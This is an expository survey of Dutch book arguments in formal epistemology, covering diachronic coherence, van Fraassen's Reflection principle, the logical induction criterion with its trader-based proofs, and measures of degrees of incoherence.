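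Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, questions whether the bookmaker can reliably tell what the later price is. Suppose Delia's price reaches 0.90, but the bookmaker misjudges it and doesn't offer the last share. If kebabs are unhealthy, she keeps 16 pence from the ticket and 70 pence from the conditional bet, so her loss was not sure. Rescorla proves that once such mistakes are possible, nobody can make a sure-loss book against a person who violates Reflection but obeys the axioms and conditionalizes. A person who follows a different updating rule remains vulnerable. The objection is good if prices are states of mind, but it has little force against a reasoner who posts her prices in public every day, as the reasoner in logical induction does.

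R. A. Briggs distinguished incoherence from self-doubt. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, incoherent beliefs approve bets that lose in every possible world, including worlds where the bettor has different beliefs. Suppose Delia's price reaches 0.90 and she accepts all three bets. In a world where kebabs are healthy but her price at 10 p.m. was something else, the same bets would leave her 6 pence ahead, because she would lose 4 pence on the ticket and gain 10 pence on the share, and the conditional bet would be void. By this test, Delia doubts herself but is not incoherent. The book against S and not-S at 0.51 does reveal incoherence, because it costs the bettor 2 cents whatever anyone believes. Briggs argued that Lewis's book also reveals incoherence, since the bettor's beliefs and plan stay fixed while T varies.

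Mahtani objected that Briggs's test still counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence, and proposed a test based on logical consistency. A set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation of its nonlogical words makes them all true. On Mahtani's view, a bettor is incoherent only if some set of bets that she accepts loses money under every such interpretation. The bookmaker sees the structure of her sentences but doesn't know what words such as "whale" and "mammal" mean. He can make a Dutch book against someone who prices "all whales are mammals" at 0.60 and its negation at 0.50, because one of the two sentences must be false whatever the words mean.

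Mahtani's other main example is Charlotte, who prices "London is a capital city" at 0.75 but is not sure that she does. She prices "my price for that sentence is 0.75" at 0.80. A bookmaker who sees her prices can buy a bet on the second sentence from her for 80 pence and collect a pound. But if "price" meant "half of the price", the second sentence would be false and Charlotte would gain 80 pence. Because her loss depends on what "price" means, her uncertainty about her own price does not count as incoherence. The same change of meaning defeats the Dutch book against Delia, since bets on her later price may then not pay out according to the price she actually has. Mahtani leaves open whether the Dutch book for conditionalization survives.

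Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form*, replies that the test is too narrow and, in another respect, useless. Under the test, we cannot fault someone who prices "Ann is taller than Bob, and Bob is taller than Carl" above "Ann is taller than Carl", because the logical form of these sentences allows the first to be true and the second false. Yet that person seems as confused as anyone who breaks the axioms. One could enlarge the logic to cover more cases, but logicians have also developed logics for "I", "now" and degrees of belief. If these words keep their meanings, the bookmaker can tell from logical form alone that Charlotte's second sentence is about her current price for the first. The test then allows the Dutch book against her again and, Pust argues, the one for Reflection too.

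Rescorla adds that people bet on what a sentence actually means, so what the bet would pay if the sentence meant something else is irrelevant. For example, a bet on whales is not a bet on whatever "whale" might have meant. Together, the two objections weaken Mahtani's test. Pettigrew instead blamed the loss on a failure to conditionalize, since nobody who violates Reflection can be planning to conditionalize. But according to the encyclopedia, the Dutch book works against people with no updating plan. The philosopher Simon Huttegger accepts that Reflection is an ideal of consistency and adds that in bad circumstances, falling short of it may be the most rational choice.

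That last answer fits Delia best. The Dutch book shows a real mismatch between her prices at two times, but it cannot show which prices are wrong. It is reasonable for her to put less trust in her 10 p.m. opinions about kebabs. Making her early-evening prices match the drunken ones would only make them worse, so she would do better to avoid betting while drunk.

### How large a sure loss can be

Hacking's escape works only if the reasoner has no plan or keeps it secret. A forecasting program that updates on new data lacks this protection, because anyone with a copy can run it on each possible set of data. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) calculated how much a bookmaker can take from such a program.

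Let P be its current forecast, and let Q be the average of the forecasts it would make after the next batch of data, weighted by how likely it now considers each batch. If the program conditionalizes exactly, P and Q are the same. Let D be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The program must always have enough money to cover the largest possible payments on everything it has sold. Under this rule, the largest sure loss, as a share of its initial wealth, is

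D / (1 + D).

Suppose the program starts with a dollar and gives rain a probability of 0.70, but its average forecast after the next batch of data will be 0.50. D is then 0.20. The bookmaker makes three trades, each with a maximum payout of α dollars:

1. He sells the program a contract that pays α if it rains, for 0.70 × α.
2. He buys from it a contract that pays α times its later probability of rain, for 0.50 × α.
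3. After the update, he buys from it a contract that pays α if it rains, at its new price.

Whatever the later probability is, the program pays that amount on the second contract and receives the same amount for the third. The payouts for rain on the first and third contracts also cancel, so the program is certain to lose 0.20 × α. Before the update, it holds 1 − 0.20 × α dollars and may owe as much as α, so α can be at most 1/1.20. With the largest α, the loss is 0.20/1.20, or about 17 cents.

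No other set of trades at the program's prices guarantees a larger loss. A sure loss L can come only from the difference between the initial contracts' values under P and under Q. This difference is at most D times the range of the contracts' possible payoffs. Because every liability must be covered, that range is at most 1 − L, so L ≤ D × (1 − L), which rearranges to L ≤ D/(1 + D). Since D is at most 1, the program's sure loss is never more than half its money.

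The formula also covers Lewis's example. If T is false and the reasoner conditionalizes, her price for S falls to 0.125. Her average later price is therefore 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.22, while her current price is 0.20. With D = 0.02 and a dollar to start with, she can lose just under 2 cents.

The bound measures disagreement between forecasts, not their accuracy, so a program that conditionalizes perfectly within a badly mistaken model has a D of 0. Reason and colleagues point out that few machine-learning models update by exact conditioning, so D matters in practice for most of them.

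### Buying low and selling high

The traders in logical induction face a reasoner much like Hacking's, since she posts each day's prices only on that day. They cannot see her plan, but they can bet on infinitely many days.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a simple trader that buys and sells on different days to prove that each sentence's price approaches a limit. Suppose the price of φ falls below 0.40 on infinitely many days and rises above 0.60 on infinitely many others. A trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one. Because traders' orders must vary continuously with prices, it has to phase its buying in gradually. It buys nothing at 0.45, and at 0.40 it buys whatever it needs to hold one full share. Between those prices it buys a proportional part of what it lacks, such as 60 percent at 0.42. It starts selling at 0.55 in the same gradual way, and at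 0.60 it sells everything.

The limit of one share is essential. Without it, the trader might buy 10 shares over several days and sell them, then buy 100, then 1,000. Each round would make a profit, but the possible loss before each sale would grow without limit, so the trader's worth would have no lower bound.

With the limit, the trader buys every fraction of a share at less than 45 cents per share and sells it at more than 55. Each full cycle earns at least 10 cents in cash, and the trader's net worth never falls below −$0.45 in any world. If the cycles never stopped, the trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for any other pair of price levels, so the price must converge.

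This trader needs no proof of φ, because it profits from price changes alone. It also uses no more information about the future than Mahtani's bookmaker does. If the price rises from 0.40 to 0.60 once and stays there, the trader makes about 20 cents and then makes no more trades.

### Expected later prices and self-trust

Logical induction also has a counterpart to Reflection. To state it, we need the reasoner's expectation of her own later price, which she can build out of ordinary prices. Suppose she prices these sentences about her later price for φ:

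| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| It will be above 0 | 1.00 |
| It will be above 0.25 | 0.80 |
| It will be above 0.50 | 0.40 |
| It will be above 0.75 | 0.20 |

Her expected later price is the average of these four, 0.60. On day n she uses n evenly spaced levels, so the estimate becomes finer over time.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a result they call "no expected net update". It applies to any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2 and so on, with each day n paired with a later day f(n) that a trader can calculate by the time it arrives. As n grows, the difference between the price of φ_n on day n and the reasoner's expectation, on day n, of its price on day f(n) approaches 0. In the long run, the reasoner cannot keep pricing new sentences at 0.40 while expecting to price them at 0.60 later.

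The three trades used against the forecasting program show why. Suppose her prices for new sentences φ_n stay 20 cents below her expectations of their later prices forever. A trader buys a share of φ_n and sells 1/n of a share in each of the n sentences about its later price. Together, these fractions pay the later price to within 1/n of a dollar. On day f(n), the trader sells its share of φ_n at the price she posts. This roughly covers what it owes on the fractions, so it keeps about 20 cents. It waits until the deductive process has confirmed the posted price before starting again with a new sentence, so its possible losses stay bounded while its total gains grow without limit.

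The self-trust theorem is closer to van Fraassen's wording. Roughly, the reasoner's current price for φ_n, conditional on her later price being above 0.95, is at least 0.95 in the long run, even if she currently thinks φ_n is unlikely.

The word "roughly" covers an important exception. Let φ_n be true exactly when its own price on day f(n) is below 0.50. If that price is exactly 0.50, φ_n is false, so her price for φ_n on this supposition should be 0, but reflection requires it to be 0.50. The exact principle therefore conflicts with the probability axioms whenever she gives positive probability to a later price of 0.50. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the conflict by replacing the sharp condition with one that fades in gradually around the boundary. A logical inductor's price for φ_n is close to 0 on the supposition that the later price is exactly 0.50, and about 0.50 on the supposition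 only that the later price is extremely close to 0.50.

A logical inductor also gradually loses the kind of uncertainty Charlotte has about her current prices. If the price of φ_n stays well inside a given range, the price of the sentence "the price of φ_n is in this range" approaches 1. The inductor remains uncertain only about prices very near the edge of the range.

Delia still shouldn't trust her drunken self. Suppose she prices a new claim about food at 0.70 every Friday and at 0.90 every Saturday night, and the deductive process later shows that about 70 percent of the claims are true. A trader that sells to her on Saturdays gains 20 cents a share on average, so she is not a logical inductor. Habitual forgetting also violates the criterion. If the process lists "dinner on day n was spaghetti" and she prices that sentence at 0.10 a year later, a trader can pay 10 cents for a share that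 is worth a dollar in every plausible world.

The logical induction criterion thus implies self-trust and also rules out the recurring lapses that would make self-trust foolish. Van Fraassen's reflection principle requires the same trust without ruling out those lapses. Delia can still be a logical inductor if she has a single drunken night, but the theorems concern only the long run, so they do not require her to trust that night's prices.

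### Conditional prices in a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. The cap is needed because a reasoner that has not yet learned that "φ and ψ" implies ψ might price "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, which would give a conditional price of 12. They also set the conditional price to 1 when the price of ψ is 0.

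Although these early values are crude, "Logical Induction" proves that the conditional prices given ψ form a logical inductor over the original theory with ψ added as an axiom. The result extends to an efficiently computable list of assumptions, added one per day. For example, conditioning a logical inductor that has no axioms on the axioms of Peano arithmetic produces a logical inductor for arithmetic.

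A reasoner who conditionalizes on a new assumption, and keeps recalculating the ratio as her other prices change, therefore continues to satisfy the criterion. But the theorem does not require this. If the deductive process lists T on day 100, her price for S on day 101 need not equal the conditional price she had on day 99. She may announce in advance that she will move to 0.60 instead of 0.50, and lose 2 cents to Lewis's bookmaker.

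### Plans, evidence and deadlines

| | Book for conditionalization | Book for Reflection | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bookmaker or trader must know about her | Her plan, before anyone knows whether T is true | Her current prices, and her later price once she has it | Only the prices she has posted so far |
| Whether prices may move without new evidence | Not if she plans the move | Yes, if she expects rises and falls to balance | Yes, if no efficient trader can profit from the moves forever |
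| When the rule binds | Today | Today | In the long run |

The reasoner can protect herself by keeping her plan secret, but only for a while. Suppose a new pair of sentences S_n and T_n appears every day, with the same prices as in Lewis's example, and the deductive process eventually settles each T_n. Whenever T_n turns out true, she moves the price of S_n to 0.60. She never announces this rule, but some efficiently computable trader has it in its program. That trader makes Lewis's bets on one pair at a time and gains 2 cents from each pair. It doesn't have to wait for S_n to be settled, because once T_n is true, the payouts on S_n and on "S_n and T_n" cancel.

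She could try to escape by moving to 0.60 on some occasions and to 0.40 on others, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict. If the two moves are equally common, Lewis's bets break even on average. But if the process also settles the S_n, and half of them are true in each group, another trader can sell at 0.60, buy at 0.40 and profit from both. Her moves can continue only if S_n is true more often when its price goes up, or if no proof ever settles it.

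This allows her to change a price just by thinking. Conditionalizing on a tautology changes no prices, so someone who changes her prices only by conditionalization never moves them without learning something new. The essay *Radical Probabilism* uses Jeffrey's term "dogmatic probabilism" for the doctrine that every rational change of belief is such an update. A logical inductor does not fit this doctrine, because it may raise the price of "the digit is 7" from 0.10 to 0.90 by running a longer calculation, on a day when the deductive process lists nothing about that digit. A trader could profit from the change only by anticipating it, which would require information about the digit itself.

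One could defend the doctrine by treating the result of the calculation as evidence, much as Pettigrew does. But the reasoner would then need coherent prices in advance for every result her calculations might produce, which is the logical omniscience she lacks.

On a given day, a logical inductor may price φ_n at 0 while fully expecting to price it at 1 the next day. The gap D is then 1, and under the rules of Reason and colleagues a bookmaker could take half of the reasoner's money. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences, the gap approaches 0 and the share of her wealth at risk shrinks with it, but the logical induction criterion sets no date by which either must be small.

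## Where the new test is stricter than the old one

Over an endless run of days, a reasoner can fail the logical induction criterion even if its prices are coherent every day and it can never face a sure loss. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the criterion as a "weakening" of the ban on Dutch books, and on any single day it is much weaker, since a logical inductor's prices may be arbitrarily incoherent.

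### A coherent reasoner who never learns

Suppose a deductive process reveals an endless series of bits, all of which happen to be 1. Let b_n be the sentence "bit n is 1", which the process lists on day n + 1. The reasoner treats the bits as independent tosses of a fair coin. She prices each unlisted b_n at 0.50, the conjunction of any two at 0.25, and so on, and she raises the price of b_n to 1 when the process lists it.

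The bettor's prices are always a weighted average of the payoffs in the worlds that are still plausible, so there is no synchronic Dutch book against her. She also conditionalizes on each new bit, which protects her from diachronic Dutch books.

But a trader can buy one share of b_n for 50 cents on each day n, and the share is worth a dollar the next day. The trader may be 50 cents down on day 1. By day 1,000 it has won 999 bets and is at least $499 ahead in every plausible world, so it exploits her.

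The two tests give different results because they use different sets of worlds. The classical argument includes every world that was possible at the start, even those where this trader would have lost its money. The criterion values the trader's shares only in worlds that are still plausible on the day, and by day 1,000 every world with a 0 among the first 999 bits has been ruled out. The trader needs no foresight, since its program just buys shares in the next bit being 1. A trader that bet on 0 would have lost steadily, but she fails the criterion if even one trader succeeds.

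The bettor can still be exploited if she learns too slowly. Suppose every bit is 1 and she uses Laplace's rule of succession, a classic rule for predicting from past frequencies. She prices the next bit at 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and at n/(n + 1) on day n. These prices are coherent and approach 1. But a trader that starts with a dollar can stake everything it has on each new bit. On day n, its n dollars buy n + 1 shares, which pay n + 1 dollars the next day. It can never lose more than its first dollar, and its winnings grow without limit.

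After n ones, the trader's dollar has grown to $1 divided by the price that the reasoner originally set on a run of n ones. Coherence allows her to set that price at 1/2^n, by treating the bits as fair coin flips, or at 1/(n + 1), by using Laplace's rule. Both prices approach 0, so the trader's dollar grows without limit. Coherence also allows her to give a probability of 0.01 to the hypothesis that every bit is 1, in which case the price never falls below 0.01 and the trader's dollar never grows beyond $100.

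### Learning ahead of proof

No algorithm can give coherent prices if worlds must respect every theorem of arithmetic. If worlds must respect only what has been proved so far, coherence doesn't constrain a theorem's price until the theorem is proved.

The essay *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* explores the second option, with a bookmaker who knows only what a theorem prover has found so far. This yields rules much like Hacking's, applied to what the prover has established. If the bookmaker is slightly better informed, the reasoner must also conditionalize on the prover's new results. None of these rules requires her to raise the price of an unproved sentence after a million similar sentences have turned out to be theorems.

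The logical induction criterion requires high prices on some theorems before they are proved. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, ..., a logical inductor's price for φ_n on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Their example is a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a particular input n proves it for that input, but the deductive process might not finish doing so until day 2^n. The sentence "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" is short, so a trader can write it down on day n.

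Suppose that sentence costs less than 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader buys one share on one of those days and waits until the process proves the sentence before buying another. It never holds more than one unproved share, so it is never more than 90 cents down, and it gains at least 10 cents each time, so it exploits the market. The same argument works for any other threshold below a dollar, so the price must approach 1. In the full proof, the trader phases in its purchases to satisfy the continuity rule. An inductor that has learned the pattern by day 20 already assigns a high probability to a sentence that the process will not prove until day 1,048,576.

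Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. A more cautious reasoner could price every sentence at 0 until the process lists it and at 1 from then on. She would eventually price every theorem correctly, but a trader could buy each day's theorem at 0 before the process lists it.

A logical inductor must also learn how sentences are related before it can tell which are true. The prices of the slow program's three possible outputs must add up to nearly 1 in the long run. Prices must likewise come close to satisfying any linear inequality between truth values that a trader can write down in time. For example, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices must add up to nearly 3, even while nobody knows which three are true. Similarly, if the slow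 program outputs 0 whenever a second program reports an error, the price of "the output is 0" cannot keep falling well below the price of "the second program reports an error". Otherwise, a trader could buy the first, sell the second, and wait for the process to rule out the worlds where it would lose.

### Digits that look random

For some sequences of sentences, a reasoner can learn only how often they are true. One example is "digit number A(n) of π is a 7", where A(n) grows so fast that nobody can compute the digit by day n. If worlds have to respect only "and", "or" and "not", a coherent reasoner may price every such sentence at 0.10 or at 0.991. A logical inductor's price must approach 0.10 if the digits are hard to predict.

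Garrabrant and colleagues define "hard to predict" using rules for selecting sentences. A rule gives each day's sentence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. The rule may use the prices so far, but only efficiently and continuously, as traders do. The series is pseudorandom with frequency p if, under every such rule, the weighted fraction of true sentences approaches p. So no such rule can pick out an endless group of digits in which sevens are unusually common or rare.

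The proof treats a trader's own purchases as a selection rule. Suppose p is 0.10 but the price falls below 0.08 on infinitely many days. A trader buys on those days, never holding more than one unsettled share in total. Its purchases select infinitely many digits by an efficient rule, so by definition about a tenth of its shares pay out. It receives 10 cents a share on average and pays less than 8, so it exploits the market. If some fast method predicts the digits, this theorem doesn't apply, and traders can use the method to push the prices away from 0.10.

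The theorem also doesn't cover every series that seems random. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own remote digit of π, and all the sentences in the block are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. If the first three blocks are false and the fourth is true, 90 percent of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the fifth block is false, the figure drops to 9 percent. The percentage may never settle, and a constant price of 0.50 will look badly calibrated most of the time.

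Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless prove that 0.50 is the right price if the digits are hard to predict. Their stronger theorem covers only patient selection rules, which put a limited total weight on sentences whose answers are not yet known. Such a rule cannot put heavy weight on a whole block before the block's answers are known.

The fair-coin reasoner would therefore be right to price the next bit at 0.50 if the bits behaved like this. Her mistake is to keep that price even when every bit is 1.

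### No extreme prices without proof

The classical argument needs the stricter rule against semi-Dutch books to stop a coherent reasoner from being certain of a sentence that could be false. A probability function is regular if it gives positive probability to everything possible. The post *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), which calls semi-Dutch books "almost-Dutch Books", states a theorem that one exists against any reasoner whose prices fit no regular probability function.

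The logical induction criterion already includes a similar rule for limiting prices. A logical inductor's price for φ must approach a limit above 0 if the axioms do not refute φ, and below 1 if they do not prove φ.

Suppose the price of an irrefutable sentence φ approached 0. A trader could buy one share for less than 50 cents, another for less than 25 cents, a third for less than 12.5 cents and so on, never spending more than a dollar in total. Since φ is always true in some plausible world, where k shares are worth k dollars, the trader's possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses never exceed a dollar. It therefore exploits the market even if nobody ever proves φ and no share ever pays.

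The limits also depend on how simple the sentence is. If φ is irrefutable and the shortest program that prints it is k bits long, then φ's limiting price is at least C × 2^(−k), where C is a positive constant.

These results allow extreme prices on a particular day. For example, in the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, most of the prices on each day's list are zero.

In the limit, however, the criterion requires more than regularity. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the infinite list of axioms of ZFC, the standard theory of sets. A reasoner who treated each axiom as an independent fair coin toss would price a bet that the first n are all true at 1/2^n. Every such price is positive, so there is no almost-Dutch book against her, but the prices approach 0. If a program can write out a list of sentences, and the list is consistent with the inductor's own axioms, then a logical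 inductor's limiting price for the first n together stays above some positive number that is the same for every n. The reasoner who gave a probability of 0.01 to "every bit is 1" also kept her prices above a positive number, but only for that one pattern.

### Why no fixed price list passes

In *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor proves that a reasoner whose prices never change fails the logical induction criterion. This is true even of a reasoner who posts a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day, although those prices are coherent and reach 0 or 1 only for sentences that can be disproved or proved. The limiting prices are not strictly a market, because no algorithm can compute them, but the definition of exploitation applies to any sequence of price lists.

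Suppose the prices are the same every day. They must be coherent, because otherwise a trader could repeat the same Dutch book forever. Now take a sequence of bits that the deductive process never lists anything about. For each m, there are 2^m sentences that spell out the first m bits, such as "the first three bits are 010". Exactly one of them is true, so their prices add to 1, and the lowest price is at most 1/2^m.

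The trader works through these sentences in order of length. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and buys a dollar's worth of the next sentence. Because the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so its worth never falls below −$1. When it reaches the cheapest sentence about the first 10 bits, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, and it is worth at least $1,023 in any world where that sentence is true. After about a million days it reaches the sentences about the first 20 bits, and the cheapest of these raises that minimum to $1,048,575. Its worth has no upper limit, so it exploits the fixed prices.

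A single world is enough for all of the trader's successes. If we start with the cheaper value of the first bit and keep adding the cheaper value of the next, we get a single infinite sequence. The price of its opening bits falls by at least half with each bit added, so the trader's highest worth in that world also grows without limit.

In arithmetic, undecidable sentences have to replace the bits. Diffractor suggested using statements that various theories are consistent. In the comments, Sam Eisenstat pointed out that some combinations of truth values for these statements are impossible, since a stronger theory's consistency implies a weaker one's. Eisenstat instead proposed self-referential sentences, similar in spirit to a construction in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents joint work with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

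A similar trader exploits the fair-coin reasoner whatever the bits turn out to be. On day n it spends a dollar on 2^n shares in the claim that the n bits after bit number 2^n are all 1. It sells the shares for a dollar the next day, long before the process reveals any of those bits. Between the two trades, its net worth in some plausible world is 2^n − 1 dollars.

These traders rely on selling at the price they paid. A logical inductor's prices keep moving, so a trader following the same plan may have to sell at a loss, and its losses may grow without bound. The criterion therefore restricts how prices approach their limits, as well as what the limits are.

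### Arbitrage and underpricing

Diffractor divides the criterion into two parts. One forbids arbitrage, in which a trader makes unlimited gains in all plausible worlds. The other forbids severe underpricing, in which a trader buys shares so cheaply that it makes unlimited gains in some plausible world, even if it loses its stake in the others.

The trader that bought theorems before they were proved and the one that bet on an endless run of ones both profited by arbitrage. The trader that bought ever cheaper shares of an undecidable sentence relied on underpricing. If prices are fixed at their limiting values, a trader can exploit them only through underpricing. These prices are a weighted average over worlds that always remain plausible, so any trader's average result over those worlds is zero, and it can't profit in all of them, as arbitrage requires.

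Diffractor thinks the rule against underpricing is too strict and suggests two weaker definitions of exploitation. Under the first, a trader exploits the prices only if its worth is unlimited in a set of worlds with positive probability. No program can list the bits of the world in which the trader beats a logical inductor's limiting prices. If one could, the price of the beginning of the sequence would stay above some positive number. Diffractor suggests that it may be unreasonable to demand protection in a world that nobody can specify.

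The effect of this proposal depends on whose probabilities it uses. If it used the reasoner's own, losing 50 cents a day on an endless run of ones would not count against the fair-coin reasoner, because she gives that run a probability of 0.

The second proposal requires a plausible world in which the trader's worth grows toward infinity, not just one in which it reaches higher and higher peaks. Diffractor's trader would fail this test because most of the sentences it buys are false even in its best world, so it is usually a dollar down.

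Eisenstat replied that another trader defeats fixed prices under this definition too. It looks for sentences φ_1, φ_2 and so on such that the conjunction of the first n costs at most 1/2^n dollars. It can find them because either a new bit or its negation will at least halve the price when added. The trader spends 1/2^n dollars on the nth conjunction, which buys at least one share, so it spends less than a dollar in total. If it finds that a conjunction costs too much, it sells its shares in that conjunction and all later ones at the price it paid, and tries another sentence. In a world where all the chosen sentences are true, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader's worth keeps growing. For example, if the bits stay hidden and are priced as fair coin flips, it can buy runs of ones for 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on. Eisenstat gave only a sketch, but expected the remaining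 work on continuity to be routine.

### Neither test implies the other

The fair-coin reasoner passes the classical test every day but fails the logical induction criterion. If someone sets a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23, it fails the classical test that day but still satisfies the criterion. So passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other, although someone who always prices S and not-S at 0.51 each fails both.

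The tests also differ when two reasoners average their prices. The average of two coherent price lists is always coherent, but *the set of logical inductors is not convex* gives an example of two logical inductors whose average is not a logical inductor. Each sentence χ_n is true exactly when the first inductor prices it below 0.50 on day n, which makes the first inductor's prices for these sentences approach 0.50. The second inductor can withstand traders with enough time to calculate the first one's prices, so its price for χ_n approaches 1 when χ_n is true and 0 when it is false.

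The average of the two prices is then close to 0.75 for true sentences and 0.25 for false ones. A fast trader that could not have calculated the answer can read it from the price. It buys when the price is near 0.75, sells when it is near 0.25, and waits for each bet to settle before placing the next. It gains about 25 cents on each bet, so it exploits the averaged market even though both original markets satisfy the criterion.

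## Measuring incoherence at a single moment

The logical induction criterion can't be used to judge a single day's prices. The classical test can, but a reasoner who has made a rounding error fails it just as a thoroughly confused one does. A more useful method is to grade the prices by how much profit a bookmaker could guarantee himself from them. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane of Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea around 2000.

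### Profit per unit staked

The loss from a Dutch book depends on the stakes. A reasoner who prices S and not-S at 0.51 each loses 2 cents if she buys one share of each, and 20,000 dollars if she buys a million of each. To compare reasoners, we have to cap the stakes. The simplest cap limits the bookmaker to trading one share in total, which he can divide among the sentences as he likes. Shares he buys and shares he sells both count toward the limit. In this example, he sells her half a share of S and half a share of not-S for a total of 51 cents, and he will owe her 50 cents whether or not S is true. His guaranteed profit is 1 cent, so her prices have an incoherence score of 0.01.

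In general, let p_i be her price for sentence i, and let w_i be 1 if the sentence is true in world w and 0 if it is false. Let b_i be the number of shares the bookmaker buys from her, which is negative if he sells. The score is

max over b of [ min over w of Σ b_i × (w_i − p_i) ], where Σ |b_i| ≤ 1.

The bookmaker chooses the bets that maximize his worst-case profit across all possible worlds. If the prices are coherent, he can do no better than making no bets, so the score is 0.

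The score also equals the distance from the reasoner's prices to the nearest coherent prices, where distance means the largest change in any single price. With prices of 0.51 and 0.51, she has to move each by 0.01. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof of this known result, using a game in which a bookmaker chooses bets and an opponent chooses probabilities for the worlds, which determine coherent prices q. The bookmaker's average profit is Σ b_i × (q_i − p_i). By the minimax theorem, the outcome doesn't depend on who chooses first. If the bookmaker goes first, the opponent puts all the probability on the world where the bets earn least, and the bookmaker receives the score. If the opponent goes first, the bookmaker stakes everything on the sentence where q_i and p_i differ most, so the opponent picks the q that makes this largest difference as small as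 possible, and the bookmaker receives the distance.

Another way to cap the stakes is to use an "escrow", a sum that represents how much is at risk, as in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019). Suppose exactly one of three sentences is true, and the reasoner prices them at 0.60, 0.70 and 0.20.

| What the escrow measures | Bookmaker's best trades | Guaranteed profit | Escrow | Rate |
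|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her largest possible loss on each bet, added up | Sell her all three | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1/3 |
| His largest possible loss on each bet, added up | Sell her the first two | 0.30 | 0.70 | 3/7 |
| Number of shares traded | Sell her all three | 0.50 | 3 | 1/6 |

The choice of escrow changes the bookmaker's best trades as well as the score. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel 2015) compares several measures and recommends one based on Dutch books, together with a matching measure of distance.

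### Opinions about mathematics

When the fault is ignorance of mathematics, Seidenfeld and colleagues divide the bookmaker's sure profit by the number of shares traded. Suppose the reasoner prices a theorem at 0.99. The bookmaker buys a share from her and is sure to gain a cent. That cent is also the most she can lose, so his profit as a fraction of her largest possible loss is 1. The fraction is also 1 at a price of 0.01, and it drops to 0 only at a price of exactly 1. The profit per share is 0.01 at the first price and 0.99 at the second, so a small error gets a small score.

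This score can rank people who disagree about a remote digit of π. If the digit is 7, someone with ten equal prices scores 0.90, and someone who is certain that it is 3 scores 1.00. But because only the largest error counts, someone who prices "the digit is 3" at 0.90 and "the digit is 7" at 0.10 also scores 0.90, although the ten equal prices look far more sensible. The ten equal prices score 0.90 whichever digit is correct, but nobody can calculate the other two scores without computing the digit.

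Seidenfeld and colleagues concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent, and they look for ways of reasoning that reduce the incoherence. Their example is a reasoner who knows only the first five decimals of π and wants the sixth, which is 2. A square inscribed in a circle covers 2/π of the circle's area, about 0.6366. To estimate this fraction, she scatters random points over the circle and counts how many land in the square. At first she spreads her opinion evenly over all values from 0 to 1. This is incoherent, because 2/π is a fixed number, but she applies Bayes' rule as if the fraction were an ordinary unknown quantity. As she adds points, her opinion converges to 2/π and her score approaches 0, with probability 1. If the proportion in the square were 0.63661977236 after 10^16 points, she would be more than 99.9 percent sure that the sixth decimal is 2.

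Someone whose prices already conflict can also use Bayes' rule to set a new price without becoming more incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three sentences is true, and she prices them at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to 0.80 instead of 1. She must now price a bet that the third sentence is true rather than the first, and the bet is void if the second is true. Bayes' rule gives 0.20 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.40. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that adding this price doesn't increase her guaranteed loss as a fraction of what she has at risk.

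The same problem arises when someone with incoherent prices learns new evidence, because the standard rule, conditionalization, assumes coherent starting prices. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) extend the diachronic Dutch book argument to such people and derive a property that an updating plan should have whether or not the starting prices are coherent.

### Whether a lower score is better

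Most reasoners cannot be perfectly coherent, so the score matters to them only if they gain something by lowering it. The same two philosophers had earlier proved that reasoners can move toward coherence in a way that both reduces the guaranteed loss and makes their prices more accurate in every possible world.

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, gives the example of Joshua, who prices heads and tails at 0.20 each. A bookmaker can buy both shares from him for 40 cents and collect a dollar however the coin lands, for a profit of 60 cents, or 30 cents per share. The nearest coherent prices are 0.50 each. The Brier score measures the inaccuracy of prices as the sum of their squared differences from the truth values, so lower scores are better.

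| Joshua's price for each side | Guaranteed loss per share | Brier score, whichever side lands up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.680 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.545 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |

Each step along this path makes him better off on both counts. But Konek adds that Joshua knows the coin lands heads only 20 percent of the time. He can choose either a safe gamble, which pays $3 on heads and $4 on tails, or a risky one, which loses him $1 on heads and pays $6 on tails. If he decides by his price of 0.20 for heads, he takes the risky gamble, which is worth $4.60 on average. Once that price passes 1/3 on its way to 0.50, he switches to the safe gamble, which is worth only $3.80. He would do better to keep his price for heads at 0.20 and raise his price for tails to 0.80.

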